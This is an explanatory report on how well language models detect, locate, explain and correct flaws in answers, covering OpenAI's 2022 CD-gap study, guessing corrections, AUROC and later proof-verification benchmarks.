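# The gap between detecting flaws and explaining them in language model critiques

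## What is the difference between detecting, locating, explaining and correcting a flaw?

People use language models to check answers, including answers that other models wrote. A model may detect a flaw by reporting that the answer is wrong, locate it by pointing to the line that contains the mistake, explain it by saying why that line is wrong, or correct it by writing a repaired answer. Experiments since 2022 have found models that do well at one of these tasks and poorly at another. In particular, some models reject a bad answer but give a wrong reason or none. The difference matters most when a person cannot easily judge the answer alone and relies on a model's written criticism.

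### Four tasks on one solution

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, print a school arithmetic problem on which the tasks are easy to tell apart. Tim pays $60 a month for cable television and wants to switch to streaming. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, less 20% for taking the two together. How much will he save? Split into four steps, a language model's solution runs:

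1. Netflix costs $10.
2. Hulu and Disney Plus together cost 80% of $10, which is $8.
3. Streaming costs $10 + $8 = $18.
4. Tim saves $60 − $18 = $42.

Step 2 is wrong. Two subscriptions at $10 come to $20, and 80% of that is $16, so streaming costs $26 and Tim saves $34. Steps 3 and 4 use the wrong $8 but add no new mistake.

| Task | Successful output |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Flawed." |
| Localisation | "Step 2." |
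| Critique | "Step 2 prices only one subscription. There are two at $10 each, so the pair costs 80% of $20, which is $16." |
| Correction | "The pair costs $16, streaming costs $26, and Tim saves $34." |

A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. If it solves the problem afresh, gets $34 and compares that with $42, it has given a correct verdict and a correction without identifying the failed step. It might also locate the flaw correctly by outputting "Step 2" but give a false critique by objecting that the discount should cover Netflix too. Of the four outputs, the critique most helps a reader who does not know the answer, because they can confirm a correct one by finding the word "each" in the question.

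Researchers have to decide what counts as a flaw before they can score detection, location, explanation or correction. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a 2026 study of physics solutions, tells the checking model that a solution may reach the right final answer and still contain a false step. The study therefore records the verdict, the number of the first wrong step and the model's confidence separately. The word "first" matters because later steps inherit earlier errors, as steps 3 and 4 do here. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) likewise tells the model to report the first critical error, or to reply 0 if there is none.

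Outside mathematics, an answer may not divide into steps that can be numbered, and it may have several flaws at once. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worked mainly with summaries. In one of their examples, a summary of a story about a quiet king places it in a medieval kingdom. The verdict is that the summary has a flaw, the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game, and the correction puts the kingdom inside *Minecraft*.

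Scoring a critique also requires a reference to compare it with. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) used long solutions in which experts had marked the errors, and scored each model separately on whether its verdict was right and whether the error it named was equivalent to the expert's. Published papers don't use these terms consistently. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, tested 17 models on what they call critique, but they scored only whether the model classified a response as right or wrong, which this report calls a verdict.

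### How a model gives a verdict

A model acts as a generator when it writes answers, a discriminator when it judges them, and a critic when it writes critiques of them. Saunders and colleagues trained single models on all three tasks jointly, so that weak critiques could not be due simply to the critic being a less capable model.

A verdict need not be a plain yes or no. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and researchers can read these numbers directly. Saunders and colleagues asked whether an answer contained flaws and computed

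Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Yes", 0.2 to "No" and the rest to other words, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The wording of the question determines whether a high score indicates a sound answer or a flawed one. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an answer was correct, so in their work a high probability of "Yes" indicates a sound answer.

The model can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, a practice known as chain of thought. On Tim's problem, a classifier that Zhang and colleagues had trained to score solutions directly gave the wrong solution a correctness score of 0.999. Their chain-of-thought verifier flagged the bundle price, and its score, averaged over several checks, was 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the scores differ this much.

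A model can reach the right verdict on a solution and still give poor written reasoning. To make training data, Zhang and colleagues considered having a model check solutions and keeping every written check that ended in the right verdict. Many of the checks kept this way were still poor, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. The researchers got better checks by showing the model a reference solution while it wrote them.

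Developers use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to predict those preferences, then adjust the generator so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The term "reward model" also covers models that estimate whether an answer is correct, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls outcome reward models. A generative reward model writes its reasons before giving its verdict.

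Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, show how such a verdict can be right for a bad reason. A user writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and offers advice in a bulleted list; the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. The reference judgement prefers the sympathetic reply for its empathy. The reward model prefers it too, but for the bullet points. A generator trained on that judgement could learn to add bullet points. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and measure it as

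correct verdicts with a mismatched reason / all correct verdicts.

A correct preference can come with a reason that endorses the error. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two judgements that both preferred the better of two responses. One identified a conversion error in the worse response. The other accepted the wrong figure as correct and based its preference largely on presentation.

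### Why raw scores cannot be subtracted

Scores for detecting, locating and explaining flaws are hard to compare directly because blind guessing earns a different score on each task. Suppose a model gets 70% of verdicts right, finds the wrong step in 55% of flawed four-step solutions, and writes a correct critique for 40% of them. These scores don't by themselves show that ability declines as the task demands more detail. On a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound answers, a guessed verdict is right half the time. A guess among *n* steps is right one time in *n*, which is 25% here, or 20% if "no error" is also an allowed reply. A guess in free text almost never names the real flaw, provided the grader demands something specific, since a vague critique such as "there is a calculation mistake somewhere" would fit many wrong solutions.

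Perception researchers have long had to account for guessing. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of how well people identify closely spaced targets, uses a standard correction. If *P* is the proportion correct and *g* is the proportion expected from guessing, the corrected score is (*P* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). For the 70% this gives 0.20/0.50, and for the 55% it gives 0.30/0.75. Both come to 40%, the same as the critique score, so the correction removes the apparent decline.

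I would not lean on the localisation figure, however.

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the step or guesses at random among all four. A model that can rule out two of them guesses right half the time. The *Bouma law* study accepts the usual interpretation of the correction only for yes/no tasks.

The baseline also depends on the proportion of answers that are flawed. Lin and colleagues scored verdicts with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged responses that were wrong and the share of wrong responses that were flagged. They report a score of 50.80 for random guessing. Since 51.63% of their responses were wrong, flagging every response would score about 68, close to the 69.94 that GPT-3.5 scored when asked only for a verdict. How often a model flags responses also depends on the prompt. Vicuna-13b, a small open model, flagged 22.04% of responses when asked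 only for a verdict and 4.8% when asked to reason first.

### Separating luck from recognition

The figures to compare are the hit rate (the share of flawed answers that a critic flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound answers that it flags). If a critic flags 80 of 100 flawed answers and 20 of 100 sound ones, its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. If it names the real flaw in only 50 of those 80 flawed answers, the other 30 correct rejections lack the right explanation, so its spurious correctness is 30/80, or 37.5%.

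Some of those 30 may be luck. The critic flags 20% of answers that contain nothing to find, and it may do the same with flawed answers in which it noticed nothing. ("Noticed" means only that the flaw affected the verdict.) If it recognised *k* flaws, then

*k* + 0.2(100 − *k*) = 80,

which gives *k* = 75. Among the other 25 flawed answers, it flagged five by luck and missed 20. So five of the 30 unexplained hits are luck and 25 remain. Put differently, the critic failed to name a third of the flaws it recognised, assuming that none of its 50 correct critiques was a lucky guess.

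These figures assume that the critic objects to answers with unrecognised flaws as often as it objects to sound answers, 20% of the time. The true rate may be higher, because flawed answers may cluster on hard or unfamiliar questions, where a critic might be quicker to object to anything. At a rate of 40%, *k* falls to about 67 and about 17 recognised flaws remain unexplained. At 60%, three times the observed false-alarm rate, *k* is 50 and luck accounts for the whole gap. So in this example, some gap remains even if the assumed rate is fairly far off.

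A single detection rate also hides differences between kinds of flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models detected 70–94% of contradictions in flawed reasoning but only 30–68% of omissions. Prompts aimed at omissions reduced misses but increased false alarms.

False alarms often come from faulty reasoning rather than guessing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports judges that reasoned their way to rejecting correct answers, for instance by deriving a slightly wrong rule for a puzzle. The same faulty derivation, applied to a flawed answer, would produce a correct verdict with a false critique. Reviewers in that study labelled 30–75% of a weak judge's correct rejections "lucky", far above the five in 80 in the worked example, but they included any rejection without the work to justify it, not just those reached by chance.

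The correction has a deeper weakness, which is that it treats recognition as all or nothing. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, invent a man called Tim who studies 1,000 objects and then has to pick them out from 1,000 new ones. His memories vary in strength, so his results depend on how strong a memory he demands before calling an object old:

| Tim's standard | Old objects called old | New objects called old | Corrected hit rate |
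|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 200 | 25 | 18% |
| Moderate | 850 | 100 | 83% |
| Lax | 900 | 500 | 80% |

Tim's memory is the same in every row, but the corrected figure ranges from 18% to 83%. LaMagna, Umino and Solessio (2024) found a similar dependence in *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*. They trained seven mice to report dim flashes, and thresholds corrected for guessing in this way were strongly correlated with the animals' false-alarm rates. The same problem would arise for a critic with graded suspicions, because a stricter or laxer prompt could change *k* without changing what the model can detect.

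For verdicts, we can avoid this problem by trying every cut-off on the graded score. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is called the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed answer gets a higher flaw score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. If two flawed answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the flawed answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Blind guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever the proportion of flawed answers.

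AUROC cannot be applied directly to critiques because they are text without a score. To compare detection and critique on the same scale, Saunders and colleagues used verdicts and critiques separately to choose between answers to the same question. They called the amount by which verdicts outperformed critiques the CD gap.

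## How was the gap between detecting and explaining first measured?

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published the first measurements of the CD gap in June 2022. They wanted people to be able to supervise models on work too hard to check unaided, and hoped that model-written critiques would point people to the flaws. That plan fails when a model can tell that an answer is bad but cannot explain why. In a short summary for general readers, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the team asked whether models "tell us everything they know".

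The researchers expected models to be better at detecting flaws than at explaining them. They pointed out that people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but may struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog. They were less sure how critiquing would compare with answering. Someone may know how to smile for a camera but be unable to say why another smile looks false. On the other hand, it is easier to criticise a poor plot than to write a good story.

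### Training one model to answer, judge and critique

Most of the data concerned topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises one aspect of a text. OpenAI's contractors read short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, and wrote one to eight questions about each. They usually included a question that the text did not address, for which the correct answer was blank. The dataset grew to over 6,000 questions with summaries, on more than 2,000 passages. For the story of the quiet king, which turns out to take place in *Minecraft*, one question was "Summarize the story's setting."

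Data collection took three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model to imitate those summaries. In the second, contractors read the model's summaries, rated each from 1 to 7 and listed what was wrong. Each critique had to raise a single issue and be specific, which ruled out comments like "This answer could be better". Contractors also graded each critique as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one below it. In the third round, they read 8 to 16 model-written critiques of a summary and marked the valid ones.

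The verdict labels needed no extra work, because a summary counted as flawed if a contractor wrote any critique of it and as sound otherwise. Contractors had to write a critique for every rating below 7, so "flawed" here means only that one person found the summary less than perfect.

| Task | Output for the *Minecraft* summary | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | "The story is set in a medieval kingdom…" | 6,235 |
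| Judge whether the answer has flaws | "Yes" | 31,279 |
| Critique the answer | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." | 15,277 |
| Judge whether the critique is valid and helpful | "Yes" | 41,724 |

The researchers trained each model on all of these tasks together, along with revising answers and some minor tasks. In the training text, the verdict came straight after the answer and before the critique, so the model gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. A critique always followed the word "Yes", so the model wrote one whenever the researchers asked, even if the summary was perfect.

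They did this with five models in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The five had learned from different text, which made their sizes a poor guide to ability, so the researchers ranked them by loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token a person actually wrote, averaged over all the tokens. A model that assigned every token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that assigned 0.25 would have a loss of 1.39.

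### Tasks that a program can mark

Nobody can be certain that a summary has no flaws, so the team added four synthetic tasks on which a short program could reliably grade both answers and critiques.

| Task | What the model must produce | What counts as a critique | Example of a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | For 505579 + 900050 = 1505629: the sixth digit from the right should be 4 |
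| 3-SAT | True-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list | A clause that the values do not satisfy | "*g* is false, or *f* is true, or *a* is true" fails, because *g* is true and *f* and *a* are false |
| Alphabetising | A list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order | "Evolve" should come after "estimate" |
| RACE | Answers to multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer to it | The answer to question 2 should be A |

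The researchers chose tasks on which a critique is easier to check than an answer, and adjusted details such as the number of digits until the tasks were hard but possible for most of the models. They trained each model on 100,000 solved problems, then added 100,000 verdicts, half of them on wrong answers, and 50,000 critiques of those wrong answers. The answers being judged came from the model's own first round of training, so models of different sizes learned from different mistakes, whereas on summarisation all five models had learned from the same data. Unlike the summarisation models, the synthetic models were not trained to judge critiques, because the program did that.

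### Putting verdicts and critiques on one scale

To compare answering, judging and critiquing, Saunders and colleagues measured how much each one improved the choice between two answers. For every question, the model writes two answers, and the researchers calculate:

- G, the average quality of a single answer, with no selection;
- D, the average quality when the discriminator scores both answers for flaws and the answer with the lower score stays;
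- C, the average quality when the model writes one critique of each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe a flaw it names, and the answer with the less severe flaw stays.

An invalid critique counts as the least severe. On the synthetic tasks, the program replaces the person and checks only whether a critique is valid. The GD gap is D − G, the GC gap is C − G, and the CD gap is D − C.

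Suppose that half of a model's answers are good, and that the quality of one answer to a question is independent of the quality of the other. A quarter of pairs contain two good answers, a quarter contain two bad ones, and half are mixed. Selection can only help with the mixed pairs. If the discriminator picks the good answer in 80% of them and the critic's objections lead to the good answer in 70%, then

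G = 50%

D = 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 65%

C = 25% + 0.7 × 50% = 60%

and the CD gap is 5 percentage points. A perfect judge would reach 75%.

A gap of five points can reflect a large difference. After the correction for guessing, a critic that is right on 70% of mixed pairs has explained only 40% of the flaws, and a discriminator that is right on 80% has recognised 60%. If neither role raises false alarms, a model with these scores would fail to explain a third of the flaws it recognised.

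The size of the gap also depends on how often pairs are mixed. If a share *p* of answers is good and the two roles are right on shares *d* and *c* of mixed pairs, then

CD gap = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*).

When *p* is 50%, a 10-point difference in skill produces the 5-point gap above. When *p* is 90%, only 18% of pairs are mixed, and the same difference in skill produces a gap of 1.8 points. Two tasks can therefore show the same gap even when the differences in skill are not the same.

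Having a discriminator choose between two answers to the same question, rather than counting its correct verdicts, removes the need for a cut-off for calling an answer "flawed". It also avoids rewarding the discriminator for merely recognising hard questions, on which most answers are bad.

The team scored the chosen answers by contractors' ratings, by the share with no flaws and by win rate, meaning how often people preferred the chosen answer to an unselected one. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. Even a perfect judge can reach only 75%, because half the time the unselected answer is the chosen answer itself, which counts as half a win. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, the win rate is (1 + *A* − *G*)/2, where *A* is the share of right answers after selection. The 65% and 60% in the example become win rates of 57.5% and 55%, so the gap between them halves from 5 points to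 2.5.

### Verdicts won on summaries, critiques on addition

The summarisation results matched the researchers' expectations. The discriminator chose better summaries than the critic did, and the CD gap was about the same in all five models. The gap was also positive on 3-SAT. It was negative on addition and RACE, which means that critiques led to better choices than verdicts. An appendix also lists alphabetising among the tasks with a negative gap, but the main results do not. Choosing answers by either verdicts or critiques gave better results than not selecting, except when a model could not do the task at all.

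The CD gap may have fallen on most of the synthetic tasks as models improved. A fall brings verdicts and critiques closer together on 3-SAT but moves them further apart on addition. On RACE the gap rose with scale. Critiques there were already close to the best possible performance, so the discriminator was most likely catching up.

The flat trend on summaries is hard to interpret. Contractors found no flaw in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries but in over 30% of the strongest models'. With these percentages, the formula above gives a share of mixed pairs that rises from about 26% to 42%. On the measure that counts flawless answers, the gap would then have grown even if the difference in skill stayed constant, so a constant gap would suggest that critics had caught up somewhat. This is only a rough guide, because two answers to the same question tend to be similar in quality,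 which makes mixed pairs rarer than the formula implies, and because ratings and win rates also reflect differences between two imperfect summaries.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task, and that it was unclear whether anyone could close it in general. They expected it to be hardest to close on realistic tasks, partly because a discriminator can use cues that no critique would mention, such as a contractor's writing style. In a simpler account for general readers, OpenAI reported that models were better at discriminating than at critiquing their own answers, and that they therefore "know about" some problems that they can't or don't articulate. OpenAI left out the tasks on which critiquing had worked better than discriminating.

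### The critic had help

The definition of C may partly explain how a model can do better at explaining flaws than at detecting them. A person or a program checks every critique, but not the discriminator's scores. The critic can therefore raise an objection that has a low chance of being right, with no penalty if it is wrong.

A model might recognise and be able to explain 60% of flaws, but also wrongly suspect 20% of sound answers. As a discriminator, it suspects only the flawed answer in 48% of mixed pairs (0.6 × 0.8) and chooses correctly. In another 44% it suspects both answers or neither and guesses, which is right half the time, so it is right on 70% of mixed pairs overall. When the same model acts as a critic, its false suspicions do not lower its score, because the checker rejects every objection to a sound answer. It is right on the 60% of mixed pairs where it explains the flaw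 and on half of the rest, or 80% overall. If half of all answers are good, D is 60% and C is 65%, so the CD gap is −5 points even though the model cannot explain any flaw that it fails to detect.

Blind guessing also helps when few critiques are possible. In the RACE example, the answer covers two questions with four options each. A critic can propose three alternatives for either question, which makes six possible critiques. If the answer is wrong, at least one of them is correct.

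Saunders and colleagues suspected that human checking of the critiques explained all of their negative gaps. They expected its effect to be small for very large models, which should easily predict how a person would judge a critique. They regarded any remaining benefit as a real advantage of keeping a person involved. They also thought critiques could do better because writing one might help a model to judge, as chain of thought does, and because it uses more computation than a one-word verdict.

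For summaries, the team could test the effect of the human check by removing it. In a variant called C_m, the model's own score for the helpfulness of its critique replaces the human judgement, and the answer whose critique scores lower is kept. C_m did about as well as C, so the human check seems to have added little on summaries. However, critiques had not beaten verdicts on summaries. The synthetic models had no training in judging critiques, so they could not supply the scores C_m requires. The team did not test its explanation of the negative gaps.

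### Eight critiques instead of one

A model may be able to explain a flaw and still write a poor critique on one attempt. One summary in the study, about Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, used "principals" where it needed "principles". The model wrote several critiques of that word. One gave the right correction and satisfied a contractor, and the model scored its helpfulness at 0.730. Another proposed adding an "l", which did not satisfy the contractor, and the model scored it at 0.127. If the researchers had sampled only the second critique, the summary would have passed as if the model had found no flaw.

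The team therefore tried versions of C with eight critiques per answer.

| Variant | Critiques written | Critiques used | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | That one | Person |
| C_8 | 8 | The one with the highest helpfulness score | Person |
| C_h8 | 8 | All eight; the most severe valid one counts | Person |
| C_m | 1 | That one | Model's helpfulness score |
| C_m8 | 8 | The one with the highest helpfulness score | Model's helpfulness score |

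On summaries, C_8 did better than C, and C_h8 did better still. The difference between C_8 and C_h8 suggests that the model often wrote a useful critique but failed to rank it first. Critiques still appeared to fall short of the discriminator even when a person read all eight, so unlucky sampling apparently explains only some of the gap. This is the study's strongest evidence for a real shortfall in explanation, since C_h8 gives the critic eight attempts and a human checker while the discriminator gets one unaided guess.

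The researchers saw no clear overall benefit from the extra critiques when no person was involved. C_m8 seemed to improve on C_m in the larger models, but the results were noisy. One problem is that a helpfulness score does not measure severity. A valid complaint about spelling can score higher than a doubtful one about a serious error, and C_m8 would then penalise the answer with the spelling mistake.

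The researchers also varied the number of answers to choose from. Selecting by critique worked better with four answers than with two, but was possibly worse with eight than with four. They concluded that their critics were not robust discriminators.

### What the researchers and their readers doubted

Every figure for summaries depends on contractors noticing flaws, and contractors who saw model-written critiques found flaws that others had missed. Random oversights would only add noise, but if people consistently overlook the same kind of flaw, the verdict labels, the checks on critiques and the ratings of the chosen summaries will all be wrong in the same direction. When two people compared critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers.

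Many of the flaws were also matters of taste. A former colleague of the team reproduces a randomly chosen example in *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a forum post with the same title as OpenAI's summary. The model had summarised a text about a 1997 cricket tournament by naming the host city and the three national teams. Its critique was that the answer should mention the winners. The suggestion is fair, but whether the omission was a flaw depends on how long a summary the reader wanted.

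Another limitation was that Saunders and colleagues trained their critics only with supervised learning, without the reinforcement learning that had already improved models on similar tasks. The critics learned to imitate contractors and were unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written. The CD gap on summaries was therefore measured with critics that had learned to write typical critiques rather than the most useful ones they could. The researchers also acknowledged that a model may be unable to put some problems into words at all, in which case the gap could stay large however much effort went into critiques.

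Readers who discussed the results online noticed that the gap varied from task to task. One thought it common sense that anybody who can explain a flaw must first have detected it, and found it interesting that RACE seemed to be an exception. The exception is less surprising given how the gap was measured. The critic always started from "Yes", and the program discarded its false objections, so the critic never had to work out whether a flaw existed. Another reader objected to treating the flat trend on summaries as a bad sign, because verdicts and critiques had both improved with scale and there was no particular reason to expect critiques to improve faster. That reader thought the gap would matter only if it remained after using better prompts and selecting the best of many critiques. C_h8 was a start on that test, but the researchers did not try asking the model to reason before it wrote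 its critique.

### Has anyone repeated the measurement?

No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison of G, D and C on later models, though OpenAI itself came closest with a simpler design. Saunders and colleagues had warned that their set-up would be hard to replicate because it needs large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training.

Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, interviewed Leike, one of the study's authors, about that design. Leike proposed planting a subtle flaw in an answer, training a discriminator to tell the flawed version from the original, and comparing the discriminator's accuracy with how often the model's critiques mention the flaw. This method requires knowing only that the altered version is worse, not what the perfect answer is. But lucky guesses raise the discriminator's accuracy while hardly helping the critic, so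 subtracting one raw score from the other would exaggerate the gap.

Leike's design also assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever the model can detect. He thought this likely because such training can adjust every part of the network at once. He argued that if a single neuron registered that a piece of code was bad, the number of examples needed to find it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Each example would rule out about half of the remaining irrelevant neurons, so around 20 examples would single out one neuron in a million. He added that real networks do not work this way.

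A year later, OpenAI's own results cast doubt on the assumption. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics from the GPT-4 family to review Python code. Contractors edited bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what each bug was. The team also trained discriminators to tell whether somebody had tampered with the code, adding a large amount of other good and bad code to make them as strong as possible. The discriminators' scores poorly predicted how well the critics did. Among the 10% of cases on which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract what the model knew, and left the gap to future work.

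The 54% does not amount to a negative CD gap. The team picked those cases because the discriminator had failed on them, and did not report how often the discriminator was right when the critics missed the bug. The critics also had the familiar advantage of a checker, since contractors compared their comments with a description of the bug. The standard critic commented on an average of four passages per answer, and the team found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs. The result does undermine one use of the measure, however. If discriminators overlook bugs that critics can describe, a CD gap of zero does not show that a model's critiques cover everything it can detect, because the discriminator may simply have been weak.

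More recent work tends to report detection and explanation side by side without putting them on a common scale. *LEDGE* (2026), a study of automatic correction in image generation, describes its untrained critic as "a good gate but a weak diagnoser". The critic left 89% of correct images alone, called for edits to 53% of faulty ones, and identified both the type of error and the object concerned in 39% of faulty ones. After the previous section's correction for false alarms, here at a rate of 11%, the critic recognised about 47 of every 100 faults. It correctly diagnosed 39, assuming that none of the diagnoses was a lucky guess. On these figures, it explained more than four-fifths of the faults it recognised, and its main weakness was failing to recognise the other 53 faults.

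## How often does a correct verdict come with a wrong explanation?

Published estimates range from under 2% to over 60% of correct verdicts. They vary partly because models and tasks differ, and partly because researchers use different methods to decide whether an explanation is wrong. Mathematical proofs are a good starting point because experts can usually agree on whether one step follows from another.

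### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on VerifierBench, a set of 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. To make the set difficult, they kept proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Experts then checked each proof and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix.

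One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. It derives a condition that any shortest curve must meet, shows that only a circle meets it, and concludes that the circle is shortest. The expert called this conclusion a fatal error because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. The proof also contains a recoverable sign error four steps earlier. A model that rejects the proof because of the sign error gives a correct verdict and identifies a real mistake, but it doesn't explain why the proof fails.

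Each model gave a verdict and a written assessment. The simpler of the two scores is the share of invalid proofs that the model rejected. For the other score, a second model compared the assessment with the expert's notes and awarded a mark:

| Mark | Response to a proof with a fatal error |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the proof, finds every relevant error and makes no serious false objection |
| 0.75 | Rejects the proof and finds the first fatal error, but misses lesser errors or adds minor false objections |
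| 0.5 | Rejects the proof, but misses the first fatal error or obscures it with false objections |
| 0 | Accepts the proof |

The marks agreed with experts' assessments 96.7% of the time. Proofs with only recoverable errors also counted as invalid, so some of the "missed" flaws are small errors a lenient reader might knowingly let pass.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a very high reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1 when its explanations were also graded. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 70.6 to 55.8, and Claude-Opus-4.8 from 37.9 to 35.0. The average drop across the eleven models was 12.3 points. Kong and colleagues concluded that judging verdicts alone substantially overestimates a model's ability to check proofs.

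It is tempting to read 55.1 as the percentage of flaws that GPT-5.5-xhigh explained, but the half marks rule that out. If *p* is the percentage of invalid proofs that a model rejected for a poor reason, and *b* the percentage that earned it 0.75, then the drop in its score is

0.25*b* + 0.5*p*.

For GPT-5.5-xhigh, the drop is 18.2 points, and the published scores are consistent with two extremes. If *b* is zero, *p* is 36.4, which means that half of the model's correct rejections had poor reasons. If *p* is zero, the model found the fatal error every time but nearly always missed something smaller. Only GPT-5.5-high, the same model at a lower reasoning setting, had a drop too large to be explained by missed minor errors alone, so at least 9% of its correct rejections must have had poor reasons.

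### How much of this is luck?

Kong and colleagues did not correct for lucky rejections, but their figures are enough to do so with the earlier calculation for a critic with false alarms. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 21.1% of valid proofs, so by that calculation it recognised (73.3 − 21.1)/(100 − 21.1), or 66%, of the flaws.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | Flaws recognised (corrected) | Score including explanation | Recognised flaws with a poor reason, at most |
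|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3% | 21.1% | 66% | 55.1 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 62% | 55.8 | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 48% | 50.8 | 23% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 36% | 35.0 | 10% |

The score is not the share of flaws explained, because GPT-5.2 would then have explained 50.8% of the flaws while recognising only 48%. A score above the recognition rate is possible if each lucky rejection earns half a mark. The last column gives the largest possible gap, calculated by making that assumption and attributing all the remaining lost marks to poor reasons. The smallest possible gap is zero in all four rows.

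The correction makes the most difference for GPT-5.2. Before the correction, up to 44% of the model's correct rejections might have had poor reasons. Most of those could be luck, since the model also rejected a third of the valid proofs.

Claude-Opus-4.8 has the smallest gap, but it also missed most of the flaws. A model that flags only glaring errors should usually be able to identify them correctly. Its score may also be slightly inflated. On valid proofs, where the quality of a critique should not matter, Claude's score still fell from 96.4 to 93.8, probably because the grading model inferred each verdict mainly from the list of errors and so sometimes counted an acceptance with a few complaints as a rejection. On invalid proofs, the same mistake would have given Claude credit for listing a flaw even when it accepted the proof.

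The larger doubt is whether unexplained rejections are luck. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness. The model objected to omitted routine steps, equivalent ways of stating a condition and harmless notation. It may have raised more of these objections to flawed proofs, if they were also more loosely written. If it raised needless objections to flawed proofs twice as often as to valid ones, it recognised 54% of the flaws, and the largest possible gap shrinks from 44% to 31%.

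Strictness can also lead a model to the right reason. A reader who demands a justification for every claim will sometimes demand one for the claim on which the proof fails. That rejection is well founded, and the correction wrongly removes it. But GPT-5.5-xhigh was strict about routine steps and still accepted 112 invalid proofs, 51 of which contained an unjustified logical leap.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested models on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results. The expert referees had agreed on all 16 proofs, 13 of which were flawed, and their reports contained 24 distinct errors. A model received credit only for objections that matched what a referee had said was wrong, with no partial credit. In a single pass, GPT-5.5 explained 54% of the errors, and about a quarter of its objections matched nothing in the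 reports. It explained 66% when it first rewrote each proof as a series of self-contained parts and checked them separately.

These percentages do measure the share of errors explained. However, Barkallah and colleagues did not report how many flawed proofs GPT-5.5 rejected, so some of the errors it missed may be in proofs it rejected for other reasons. There were also only 24 errors, so each one changes the result by about four percentage points.

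### Noticing an error without finding it

Researchers had separated verdicts, locations and reasons before these studies. In *MR-GSM8K* (2023), annotators recorded whether each solution to a school arithmetic problem was correct, which step went wrong first, and what the reasoning should have been at that point. They checked the whole solution for flawed reasoning even when the final answer was right. Models had to supply all three, and the benchmark compared their account of the error with the annotators'.

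Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, compared how often models notice an error with how often they locate it. They began with 450 solutions to competition problems in which human annotators had approved every step. The median solution had 13 steps. A language model rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. Three models from 2025 then read both the altered and the intact solutions and, for each one, gave the number of the faulty step, or −1 if they found none.

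| Judge | Altered solutions flagged | Intact solutions flagged | Errors recognised (corrected) | Altered step identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 76% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 49.3% | 77% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 40.4% | 90% | 68.0% |

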